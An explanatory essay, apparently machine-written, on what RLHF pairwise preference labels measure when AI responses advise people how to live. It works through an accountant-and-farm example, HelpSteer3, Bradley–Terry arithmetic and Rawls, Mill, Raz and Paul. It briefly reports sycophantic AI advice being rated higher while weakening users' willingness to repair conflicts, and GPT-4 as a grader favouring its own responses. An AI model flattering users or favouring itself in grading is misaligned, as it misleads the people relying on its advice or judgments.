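# What pairwise preference labels measure when AI responses concern how to live

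## How preference labels are made, and which conversations concern how to live

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person marked as better. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect these labels in large numbers and train the assistants on them. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it suits tasks that have no answer key. For example, no program can check whether a condolence letter is kind, so developers show people two letters and ask which is better.

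People also ask assistants how to live, such as whether to leave a job, end a relationship or move home. A rater may prefer one response because they judge its advice to be good, or because it reads well, agrees with the user, sounds safe or fits the rater's written instructions. The label enters training in the same form whatever the reason, and the advice that later users receive depends partly on which reasons were most common.

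### One question and two responses

For example, an accountant asks an assistant whether she should leave a secure job to help run her sister's farm, and the assistant drafts two responses. One recommends staying because small farms often lose money, she would give up a pension, and she could do her sister's books at weekends. The other recommends leaving because she wrote warmly about the farm but not about the office, her qualification will stay valid, and the sisters could agree on a salary and a trial year before she commits.

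Staying and leaving are life options, the courses of action that the responses recommend. A rater who marks one response as better picks both a text and the life option it recommends. Because the two vary together (statisticians call this confounding), the label alone cannot show which of them led to the rater's choice.

### From the choice to the trained assistant

Companies seldom publish how they collect labels. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert calls this the most opaque part of the process and names the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA as the best open examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of these datasets, with more than 40,000 comparisons, was built. The team took prompts written by real users and had two different models from a pool of 17 respond to each. Three to five raters then read each pair independently.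 Each rater either compared the responses on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, or declared neither valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Raters could search the web but could not consult a language model.

Suppose five raters compare the two responses to the accountant's question. Two prefer the stay response and score the pair −2. Three prefer the leave response, one slightly (+1) and two plainly (+2 each). Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most, here +1, +2 and +2, then average and round them. The result is +2, a plain preference for leaving, which doesn't show that two raters preferred the stay response. If only three raters had read the pair and scored it −2, +1 and +2, the spread would have exceeded the limit and the pair would have been dropped from the dataset. Wang and colleagues' reason is that a large spread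 suggests an overly subjective task, or raters who missed something important. That seems sensible for a coding question, but when the question is about a way of life, the disagreement may be the most informative thing the raters produced.

The surviving labels go into a reward model, a model that learns to predict which responses people will prefer. It gives every response a single score, r, and a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

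P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the stay response, A, has a score of 0.9 and the leave response, B, has a score of 2.0. The difference r_A − r_B is −1.1, and exp(1.1) is about 3, so the model's predicted probability that a rater would choose the stay response is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made more probable. A new label in favour of staying shifts the scores about three times as much as one in favour of leaving, because the model gave staying a lower probability.

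The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both responses changes nothing. The scores therefore have no meaningful zero point, and a high score does not mean that the life option is good, since both options might be bad for her. The figure of 0.25 could arise because a quarter of raters are firmly convinced that she should stay, or because every rater is torn but leans towards the farm.

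In the last step, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A nurse who later asks about joining a brother's bakery therefore gets advice partly shaped by how people chose between responses to other users' questions.

Fitting a reward model uses little of what a rater thought. A choice between two responses contains no reasons, and the formula doesn't use written justifications, even when a company collects them. It usually omits the strength of the preference too. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces graded choices to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model. Raters can record doubt only if the interface allows it. The public comparison site Arena has let voters choose a tie, but the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude had no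 midpoint, so a rater who found both responses equally defensible still had to favor one.

Even when a dataset records how strongly raters preferred one response, it is hard to know what that strength reflects. In HelpSteer3, raters from one contractor tended to report strong preferences, while raters from another mostly chose scores near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor may have trained its raters to judge more strongly, though easier prompts in the second group could also explain the difference.

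It may also be wrong to reduce preferences to a single score. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, the classical justification for doing so, assumes among other things that preferences are complete and transitive. Transitivity means that a person who ranks the farm above the office and the office above retraining must also rank the farm above retraining. Lambert argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for preference labels, which change over time, depend on framing, and combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste.

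### Who does the choosing

Discussions of "human preferences" often pool four kinds of people who stand in very different relations to the accountant.

More than 6,400 paid raters from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3. A paid rater knows nothing about the accountant beyond what she typed, cannot ask her anything, and will never learn what she did. The rater may also be trying more to satisfy the instructions than to advise her well. Lambert lists as open questions whether labels that people make at work apply to the people who use the product, and whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

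Users who rate their own conversations know far more. When the accountant presses thumbs-up, or picks between two responses that ChatGPT shows her side by side, she has her sister and her savings in mind. But she does it within minutes, before she has lived with either option. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, measured a similarly quick reaction by using an automatic classifier to look for satisfaction or annoyance in the user's next message. Self-expression, which covers chitchat, role play, relationships and personal reflection, had the highest ratio of good to bad exchanges of any group of topics, at more than seven to one, compared with 2.7 to one for technical help. Part of that gap may be because bad code fails at once, while a bad decision about a farm takes years to show.

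Researchers recruit study participants to compare responses, often about an imagined situation. The researcher can keep the rest of the text the same and change only the recommendation, which no company's ordinary data allow. But participants don't face the consequences of a situation they only imagine. A participant who imagines being the accountant, for example, doesn't risk losing a pension.

Experts have training that the other groups lack. For the science, coding and foreign-language parts of HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree, work experience as a software engineer, or fluency in the language. They set lower requirements for the general part, where the accountant's question would most naturally belong, and it is not obvious what higher ones would be. An agricultural economist can judge the farm's cash flow, and a careers adviser can judge how hard it is to return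 to accountancy after three years away, but neither qualification covers what the accountant would come to regret.

### What it would mean for a label to measure a good life

In measurement research, a construct is what a measurement is meant to capture, such as intelligence, pain or the value of a life option, and validity is the degree to which the measurement does so. The same label can have high validity for one construct and almost none for another. If most raters prefer the leave response because it is warmer and better organised, their labels are good evidence of which response people like to read but poor evidence of whether the accountant should move to the farm.

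Agreement between raters does not show what they were responding to. HelpSteer3 reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to their filtering, which removed outlying scores and disputed pairs. But even without filtering, raters could reach 0.89 by all responding to the same feature, such as the length of the paragraphs.

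### Which conversations count

A conversation concerns how to live when a user asks what to do and the answer depends on what would be good for that person as well as on facts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a similar but wider definition, which covers people asking what they specifically should do in their personal lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" It excludes requests for objective information or for opinions in general terms. Anthropic sorted the remaining conversations into nine domains, including careers, parenting, ethics and spirituality.

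The accountant's question clearly concerns how to live, as does a question about whether to end a marriage or emigrate. Other questions are borderline. "What is regenerative agriculture?", one of the examples that OpenAI gave its topic classifier, is a request for information, although the accountant might well ask it while making her decision. If she asks for a draft of her resignation letter, she is treating the decision as made. Questions about medication dosage, which Anthropic counts among the high-stakes guidance people seek, are personal and serious, but a pharmacist could check the answer. OpenAI's examples for "relationships and personal reflection" include a user wondering what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary, which is a personal question but hardly one about how to live.

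The usage figures depend on these boundaries, so they are best read as rough estimates. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and classified about 38,000 of those, or 6%, as personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Career guidance was therefore about 1.5% of the 639,000 and relationship guidance about 0.7%, and many of the career questions were probably about something smaller than whether to leave a job. Anthropic's 2025 category, "affective conversations", only partly overlaps with guidance, since it covers companionship and romantic role play as well as coaching and interpersonal advice.

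Chatterji and colleagues classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025 and put 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. The share that concerns how to live could be higher or lower, because that category includes messages from people who only want to share good news, and none of the classifier's 24 categories covers decisions about work or life. The classifier could have put the accountant's message under how-to advice or "other". Practical guidance as a whole, which runs from tutoring to fitness plans, made up about 29% of messages. Users sent some 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

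More recent figures are consistent with the estimate but don't narrow it. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance remains among the leading uses of ChatGPT, and that seeking information or clarification is still the largest category outside work. Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025), which draws on 37.5 million Copilot conversations, describes a rise in requests for guidance on relationships, decisions and life planning.

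### What the older datasets contained

Conversations of this kind also seem to have been scarce in the early public preference data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three datasets from the first years of RLHF and related training. Five researchers read 6,501 items from Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons and assigned each to one of seven values. Information seeking accounted for 37% of items, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, well-being and peace for 6%, and justice and rights for 3%. Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these assignments and ran it on all three datasets, and information and knowledge dominated again. Justice and rights accounted for 0.04% of a set of OpenAI comparisons built around web research.

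The audit's categories mostly follow the topic of a conversation, so they can't show that raters cared about facts and little about well-being. For example, the audit put a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel under wisdom and knowledge, and a question about losing ten pounds quickly under well-being. If it had picked up what raters valued, the responses they chose should differ from the ones they rejected, but wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of chosen items and 33.71% of rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. The design made a difference unlikely in any case, because the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each item (around a hundred words), and the two versions of a conversation in Anthropic's dataset are usually identical up to the final reply. The audit is therefore decent evidence that early reward models had few examples about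 well-being to learn from, but almost no evidence about how raters judged those few.

### What human comparisons are still for

Human raters no longer do all of this work. Developers can reward correct results directly when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. For other tasks, another AI model often compares the responses, guided by a constitution (a document that sets out how the assistant should behave) or a rubric written by experts.

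To train Claude on relationship guidance, for example, Anthropic wrote synthetic scenarios, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude, rather than a human rater, grade how well they followed the constitution. Staff checked a small portion of these grades by hand, and the company tested the new models on some of the conversations that users had shared by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If the accountant's two responses went through this process, the outcome would reflect one model's reading of the constitution, and any human judgment about good lives in that outcome would have come from the people who wrote the constitution.

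Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that tasks without verifiable answers still need human comparisons. They noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models. They also noted that GPT-4, when used as a grader, tended to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. Companies also use human comparisons in evaluation, to decide which model people like better. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

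Outsiders cannot work out how much of a current assistant's advice about jobs and farms comes from human labels. Companies now publish descriptions of how they intend their models to behave, but Lambert points out that almost nobody outside these companies can trace the path from those descriptions through the data to a model's behavior.

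## What a considered judgment about a way of life requires

To tell whether a label measures the value of a life option, it helps to know what a good judgment about that value looks like. Philosophers have described such judgments in detail. In two of the best-known descriptions, a judge compares competing things and picks one, much as a preference labeler does. The judge and the labeler differ mostly in what they know and why they pick as they do.

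### Rawls on judges and judgments

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls wanted to test moral principles as reliably as scientists test theories. He planned to collect the moral judgments most likely to be correct and then look for principles that would reproduce them. The plan depends on which judgments he collects, so he set conditions on both the judge and the judgment.

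For Rawls, a competent judge has four traits. The first is intelligence, but only a normal amount, because Rawls assumed that moral insight is not reserved for brilliant people. The second is knowledge, both of what an average person knows about the world and of the particular facts of the case. The third is reasonableness, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and allowing for one's own biases. The fourth is sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake. Ideally the judge has experienced the goods in question, but Rawls accepts imagination as a substitute, since nobody can experience everything. Judges must not use their own preferences to decide what an interest is worth to someone else. For example, a rater who hates early mornings shouldn't count them against the farm unless the accountant hates them too.

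Rawls then lists seven conditions that make a competent judge's verdict a considered judgment:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other, for instance by being punished.
2. The judge has nothing to gain personally from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests and not a hypothetical one. Preferably it is also fairly easy and of a kind that comes up in ordinary life.
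4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. The judgment is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
7. The judgment is intuitive, meaning that the judge did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles. It may still follow long inquiry and reflection.

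A considered judgment in this sense is only a judgment that, given the facts and the competing interests, one interest should have preference over the others. It does not include reasons. A pairwise label has nearly the same form, so its lack of reasons does not by itself disqualify it as a considered judgment.

A paid rater who compares the two responses to the accountant easily meets some of these conditions. Nothing happens to the rater if the farm fails, and if the prompt came from a real user, the case is not hypothetical. But neither the accountant nor her sister can explain her side to the rater. A rater who follows written guidelines may also fail the condition of intuitiveness. Rawls included it because nobody can honestly test a principle with judgments reached by applying it. If the guidelines favor caution about money and raters choose the stay response for that reason, their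 labels are no evidence that caution is right.

The three-to-two split among the five imagined raters fails the condition of stability. Rawls gives a similar example, in which a third of the judges decide one way, a third the other way, and a third don't know, and he concludes that none of them has made a considered judgment. He would therefore discard the case, much as the HelpSteer3 team discarded pairs with widely spread scores. That makes sense for someone who is gathering dependable data and can start with the easy cases, but it is less help to an accountant with a hard case.

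Rawls also designed his conditions for a different kind of question. He distinguishes judgments about the moral worth of persons, the justice of actions, and the value of objects and activities, and his principles cover only the justice of actions. Whether the accountant would live better on the farm is mostly a question about the value of activities. The ban on personal gain makes sense when a judge divides something between two people, but here it would disqualify the accountant herself, who knows more about her life than anyone. The sensible adjustment is to keep the ban on outside pressures, such as a threat or a payment for one verdict, but let the judge care how the life turns out.

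Rawls defines a competent judge by traits such as knowledge and open-mindedness, never by the judge's verdicts, because he wants to use those verdicts as evidence. The same precaution applies to choosing raters. A company that keeps only the raters who agree with its own staff can't cite their agreement as evidence that the staff were right.

### Mill's comparison by people who know both

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863) contains an older test that is even closer to a pairwise label. Mill holds that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. To tell which of two is better, he proposes in chapter 2 asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable pleasure. In a passage that *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* quotes, Mill adds that if the qualified judges differ,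 the majority decides. He applies the test to whole "modes of existence" as well as to single pleasures.

For the accountant's question, the qualified judges are people who have worked both in an accounts office and on a small family farm. Suppose she finds twenty, and twelve of them preferred the farm. That is far from "almost all", so the majority rule applies and favors farming. But twenty tosses of a fair coin produce twelve or more heads about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence even about people who have done both. A vote of nineteen to one would be much stronger evidence about them, though the accountant might still be more like the one who disagreed.

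Mill's test excludes moral obligation. A woman who left an office job for a farm because her sister couldn't cope might say she would do it again, although she had enjoyed the office more, but her sense of duty wouldn't count in the farm's favor. Mill also sets aside the moral qualities and consequences of a mode of existence, and asks only which of the two is more agreeable to the feelings. The lost pension and the sister's relief are consequences, so the test covers only part of what makes the farm a good or bad way of life.

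Mill anticipated the objection that many people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower one. He replied that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher one through lack of time or opportunity, and he doubted that anyone equally capable of both had ever "knowingly and calmly" preferred the lower. His reply has some force, since a former accountant who has spent ten years outdoors may no longer be able to enjoy a day of close work at a desk, and may judge the office unfairly as a result. But it also lets Mill dismiss any judge who prefers the lower pleasure. Rawls's precaution guards against this by requiring evidence of the lost capacity that doesn't depend on which pleasure the judge preferred.

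### When a preference is evidence of welfare

Economists face a related problem when they use cost-benefit analysis to assess public policies. They infer what people prefer from what they are willing to pay, and measure people's welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the idea that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. People often want things for other people's sake, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them.

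Hausman and McPherson nevertheless defend using preferences as evidence. If people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. Suppose the accountant wants to move because she expects to thrive on the farm, and she has spent time there and read its accounts. Her preference is then good evidence that the move would benefit her. If she wants to go only because her sister is desperate, her preference is better evidence of her loyalty than of her own good. If she wants to go because she mistakenly believes that small farms usually pay as well as accountancy, her preference is weak evidence that the move would benefit her.

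A rater who chooses for a stranger doesn't meet the condition of self-interest, so Hausman and McPherson's argument doesn't cover the label. A rater who daydreams about farming may prefer the leave response for that reason. That preference is possibly a small clue about the rater's welfare, but it isn't evidence about the accountant's.

Concern for the accountant could perhaps take the place of self-interest. Parents and close friends sometimes judge a person's interests better than the person does, and a conscientious rater may want the accountant to do well. But the argument would then require the rater to be a reasonably good judge of *her* interests, with only her message to go on. Self-interest also gives people a motive to find things out. The accountant may lose her savings if she misreads the farm's finances, a risk the rater doesn't share.

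The evidential view has critics even where people choose for themselves. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that it does not yet fully solve the problem it was meant to solve. One difficulty is how to check it. People trust a new thermometer because they can compare it with others, but there is no equally accepted second measure of what is good for someone. The view appealed partly because it seemed to avoid the question of what welfare is. Gil Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* quotes a later statement by Hausman that preferences can serve as evidence whatever theory of welfare one accepts. But one apparently has to know something about what welfare is to say when preferences are *good* evidence of it.

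Other philosophers deny that preferences are mere evidence of welfare. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends the view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her informed preferences. This disagreement makes little difference to raters. On either view, the preference that matters most is the accountant's, and a rater's label is at best a guess about what she would want if she were well informed.

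### A reward for preferring something does not make it preferable

An influential tradition in philosophy ties value closely to preference. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, trace it to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that calling one good better than another means that it is correct to prefer the first. If Brentano was right, a record of correct preferences would show which things are better.

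People can have excellent reasons to prefer something that isn't good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. The threat gives you a strong reason to prefer the mud, but philosophers call it the wrong kind of reason because it doesn't make the mud any more valuable.

Derek Parfit distinguished reasons that come from facts about the thing wanted from reasons that come from facts about wanting it. Suppose the accountant will hurt her sister by staying in her job. That consequence counts against staying. Now suppose her sister will be hurt if she learns that the accountant *wanted* to stay, whether or not the accountant stays. That gives the accountant a reason to get rid of the wish, or at least hide it, but no reason to think that staying would be worse.

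Parfit's distinction doesn't sort every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a demon who will kill anyone who doesn't admire him. The threat is a fact about the demon, so it should be the right kind of reason to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. Some philosophers respond that a threat is never a reason to value something, only a reason to want to value it or to try. Others say that the right reasons are those that make an attitude *fitting*, which critics find uninformative without an explanation of fittingness. Philosophers disagree about how to define the boundary, but there is wide agreement that the demon's threat in the mud example has no bearing on whether the mud is worth valuing.

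Labels are even easier to distort than preferences. Suppose a contractor pays raters a bonus whenever their label matches the majority, and one rater expects most of the others to choose the stay response. The bonus is a good reason to mark that response as better, but it has no bearing on where the accountant would live well. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, incentives attached to a desire don't show that its object is desirable. Crisp's demon demands a real preference, which is hard to produce on command. The contractor requires only a click, so the rater can mark the stay response as better while still believing that the farm would be better.

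Paying raters becomes a problem when the reward depends on which response they pick. An hourly wage that is the same for either choice gives them no reason to favor one, and a bonus for careful reading might improve their judgment.

### Why Raz needs judgments about worthwhile options

The choice is the accountant's, but the philosopher Joseph Raz, who valued autonomy highly, thought that other people also have to judge the value of options like hers. Raz was a perfectionist, meaning he thought that some ways of life are better than others and that politics should take this into account. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes his 1986 claim that autonomy is "valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good."

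Raz holds that people need a range of worthwhile options to lead autonomous lives. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody coerced him, but he can't live on his own terms because the few choices he has left are trivial. Anyone who wants to support other people's autonomy therefore has to judge which options are worth having. A London Review of Books review of Raz's *Ethics in the Public Domain* explains the political version of this view, in which governments should make a range of lives that are capable of being good available to people, without promoting any particular one.

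In *The role of well-being*, Raz (2004) summarizes well-being as the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. Anyone applying this account to the accountant must also decide whether helping to run the farm is a valuable goal, whether she would pursue it wholeheartedly and whether she is likely to succeed. A stranger with general knowledge might be able to judge the first, but the other two depend on facts about her.

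*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that Raz's claim about the pursuit of the good is too strong. Wall argues that some people may need access to bad options to have an adequate range of choice, and he thinks a person can be autonomous while choosing the less valuable option. But when he assesses a range of choice, he counts the actual value of the options as well as how valuable they seem to the chooser, so his view, though more permissive than Raz's, also requires judgments about value.

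Applying these theories requires knowing whether each option is worthwhile, which is different from knowing which is better. If the office and the farm are both worthwhile, a follower of Raz can leave the choice to the accountant. A pairwise label only compares the options, so it doesn't show whether either is worthwhile.

### Nobody has lived both lives

Mill's test depends on people who have experienced both options, and Rawls also prefers judges with direct experience. But nobody has lived this accountant's next thirty years both in the office and on the farm. Someone who has done both kinds of work did them at different ages, and the first may have changed how they felt about the second.

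L. A. Paul developed this kind of worry in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. People can't know beforehand what having a child will be like for them. Afterwards they may be glad of their choice partly because parenthood changed their preferences, and it isn't obvious why the later preferences should count for more than the earlier ones. If moving to the farm is like this, neither the accountant nor a rater can work out in advance how much she would value it.

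Rawls would appeal to imagination, since he allows a judge to appreciate an unfamiliar interest through "an imaginative experience of it". Paul argues that people can't do this with a transformative experience. The better reply is that only part of the accountant's decision is transformative. She can find out the farm's income, the hours and what would happen to her pension. She can ask people who have made a similar move, including some who came back. The leave response suggested a trial year, from which she would learn more than she could by imagining the move.

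Paul accepts that other people's reports are evidence, but she objects to letting them settle the matter, because a person who does so sets aside her own point of view when deciding about her own life. That concern applies mainly to the accountant, because a rater never had the accountant's point of view and has to rely on indirect evidence anyway. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. If that is the right question, the accountant can answer it much better than any rater, however well informed.

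### Two good lives may have no ranking

A more troublesome objection is that there may be no correct label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of friendship and understanding. Both may be good but not comparable in a way that lets anyone rank lives with different proportions of each.

The usual argument starts from a small improvement. Suppose that after long reflection the accountant thinks neither the office (O) nor the farm (F) is better. Perhaps they are exactly equal in value. Now her employer offers her another $500 a year, which makes the office slightly better than it was (O+). If the two options had been equal, the raise should settle the matter:

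V(O) = V(F) and V(O+) > V(O), so V(O+) > V(F)

Yet many people in her position would say that $500 doesn't settle it. If they are right, the options were not equal to begin with, although neither was better. Raz called such options incommensurable and took this to mean that they can't be compared. Ruth Chang argues that they can be compared, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

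A sceptic can reply that one option is better and the accountant can't tell which. If she might be wrong by the equivalent of $20,000 a year, a raise of $500 won't remove her doubt. This explanation is hard to rule out and probably fits many real decisions, but it seems unlikely to fit all of them, since people often still feel torn after they have learned everything they wanted to know.

A forced choice can hide whether two ways of life are on a par or one is slightly better. Suppose that 100 careful raters all think the office and the farm are on a par, but the interface doesn't allow ties. Small features of the text might lead 55 of them to pick the leave response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in score is the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. A reward model would learn the same difference if the farm really were slightly better and the raters were only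 moderately good at noticing.

A tie button would help, but it would lump together raters who think the options equal, raters who think them on a par and raters who have no idea. Researchers could add the $500 raise to the stay response and ask again. Raters who thought the options exactly equal should now choose staying, but most of the others should still choose the tie, so the test wouldn't separate parity from ignorance.

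This objection also changes what stability can mean. Rawls thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment when competent people disagree about it. But if two lives are on a par, competent people may disagree about which to choose without anyone being mistaken. Wall, who borrows the idea from Robert Nozick, assumes that many choices are like this, and that people can shape lives of their own by choosing between options that have no objective ranking. In such cases, stable agreement that both options are worthwhile would be a better sign of competence than agreement that one is better.

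### Whether anyone meets the standard

No rater meets all these conditions, and perhaps no one does. Some of the conditions conflict. The sister knows both the accountant and the farm, but she needs the help and so has a strong interest in the answer. A stranger is impartial but knows very little. Close friends fall somewhere in between, and they may not want the accountant to move away.

Rawls's standard is less demanding than it first looks. He asks only for normal intelligence, admits that his tests are vague, and points out that people already recognize others as reasonable enough to settle their disputes. He also allows that when a considered judgment conflicts with a well-supported principle, reflection may show that the judgment is wrong.

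Most of the conditions are matters of degree. A friend who spends an evening talking the decision through comes closer to meeting them than a rater who reads one message, and that rater comes closer than one who skims it. Lack of knowledge or time makes a judgment weaker evidence, as a doctor's opinion is weaker without a blood test. Lack of independence can be worse. If a rater chose the stay response only to earn a bonus, the label provides no evidence about the accountant's life, because her life played no part in the choice.

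For judging labels, the standard comes down to five conditions:

- Knowledge of the options. The judge knows what the office and the farm would involve, including the money, from experience or from people who have done both.
- Knowledge of the person. The judge knows what the accountant cares about and what she is good at, and doesn't substitute their own tastes for hers.
- Time. The judge has had long enough to look into the facts and to consider the case for each option.
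- Independence. The judge has no reason to favor one answer apart from the merits of the options.
- Stability. The judge would give the same answer next month and after hearing the best case for the other side, even if the answer is that neither option is better.

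## Judging a response and judging the option it recommends

The five conditions above describe a good judgment about a way of life, but companies ask raters to judge responses. The quality of a response can differ from the quality of the option it recommends, as when a clumsy answer recommends a good option.

Suppose the response advising the accountant to leave is clear, warm and well organised, but the farm has lost money for six years and the sister hasn't told anyone. Nobody could have written a much better response from the accountant's message, yet she might lose her savings by following it. Suppose another response reads, in full, "dont do it, my uncle went in with his brother and they lost the house." Most raters would mark it as the worse response, and they would be right, even though it recommends the better option.

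A response can argue well for a bad option, just as a barrister can give an excellent closing speech for a guilty client. People who get advice from AI don't always judge the response and the option separately. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic advice, which affirms the user more than the case warrants, higher in quality, although it left them less willing to repair a conflict.

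### Good as an answer

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the labels used in RLHF as judgments of goodness of a kind. Someone making such a judgment might call something a good knife, or a good closing speech, without calling it good overall. Raters typically answer questions such as how well a response follows the user's instructions, or whether it is harmless.

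Tan and colleagues contrast these judgments with all-things-considered preferences, which concern what is better overall, counting moral and social considerations. They also distinguish welfare preferences, which concern what is better for the person who holds them. The accountant's decision involves both, because she wants to know whether farm life would suit her and whether she ought to go, given what her sister needs. A rater who marks one response as the better answer expresses neither kind of preference.

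Tan and colleagues still think labels are useful, because an assistant should meet the standards of its role and labels help a model learn those standards. They propose, for example, that a good assistant faced with a hard choice helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. By that standard, a response that told the accountant what to ask her sister, and recommended neither the office nor the farm, might be better than both original responses. A label in its favor could be excellent evidence of how an assistant should respond without being evidence of whether the farm would be better for her than the office.

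Advice is good partly because it recommends the better option. A medical answer isn't good if the drug it recommends doesn't work, and the same goes for advice about how to live. But a rater can look up whether the drug works, not whether the accountant would be happy on a farm. So even a rater who thinks a good answer must recommend the better life will probably decide mostly on what is easy to see, such as clarity and tone.

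The wording of the question can also change which response wins. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 49 people with advice-giving jobs, such as teachers and counsellors, to rank four replies to posts about self-discipline. Human comments that a language model had polished ranked first for overall effectiveness. They fell to third when raters imagined someone following the advice for months, behind two sets of replies that had started from a model's draft. The study was small, the replies differed a lot in length, and raters could only guess at long-term benefit. But the same people ranked the same texts differently under the two questions, so they didn't take "most effective overall" to mean only "most beneficial".

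### An ordering without reasons

Suppose two raters both prefer the leave response, one because she thinks the accountant sounds bored by her work, and the other because he thinks family should come before money. Their labels are identical, but if a nurse who loves her ward asks whether to join her brother's failing bakery, the first rater's reason favors staying and the second's favors joining. The labels don't show which advice either rater would give her.

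*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes this complaint about preferences in general. A preference ranks one thing above another but leaves out *why* someone holds it. Rankings therefore mix people's values with social pressure, passing fads and addiction. Someone who puts career before relationships produces the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others.

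Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences by, for example, excluding choices people make while addicted or adjusting for bias and ignorance. Edelman and colleagues reply that each correction requires a standard from outside the preferences to decide which choices to exclude. A developer who wants to discard labels that reflect a rater's taste for the countryside also needs an outside standard, and has no way to identify those labels.

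More comparisons would help somewhat. A developer who asked both raters about the nurse would learn that they differ, but would first have to suspect that love of one's work and duty to family were the reasons at issue. Edelman and colleagues point out that the possible comparisons are endless, so choosing which to collect already takes some theory of what people value.

The considered judgments that Rawls used don't include reasons either, but he selected the judges and their circumstances in advance, so he had grounds to presume that their reasons were decent. A developer with a file of labels usually has much weaker grounds to presume this about the labelers.

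### Confounding in numbers

The difference between two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a rater picks one response to the probability that the rater picks the other. The log-odds are zero when the rater is equally likely to pick either response. In the simplest models, the log-odds are the sum of the separate influences on the choice.

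Suppose, with invented numbers, that polished writing adds 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever response has it. An agreeable manner, such as praising the accountant for thinking of her family, adds 0.8. All the raters also think that leaving is the better option, which adds 0.3 to the leave response. If the stay response is polished and agreeable and the leave response is plain, the log-odds of choosing the stay response are:

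1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.5

The probability that a rater marks the stay response as better is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, although all the raters think the accountant should leave.

Now swap the styles, so that the leave response is polished and agreeable and the stay response is plain:

−1.0 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −2.1

The stay response wins 11% of the time. Style helps it in one comparison and hurts it equally in the other, so averaging the two log-odds cancels the effect of style and leaves the effect of the option, (1.5 − 2.1)/2 = −0.3. If the two responses matched in style, the stay response would win 43% of the time.

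Half the difference between the two results is 1.8, which is the combined effect of polish and agreeableness. Separating the two effects requires two more comparisons, each between a polished response and an agreeable one.

| Stay response | Leave response | Log-odds of choosing "stay" | Share choosing "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and agreeable | Plain | 1.5 | 82% |
| Plain | Polished and agreeable | −2.1 | 11% |
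| Polished only | Agreeable only | −0.1 | 48% |
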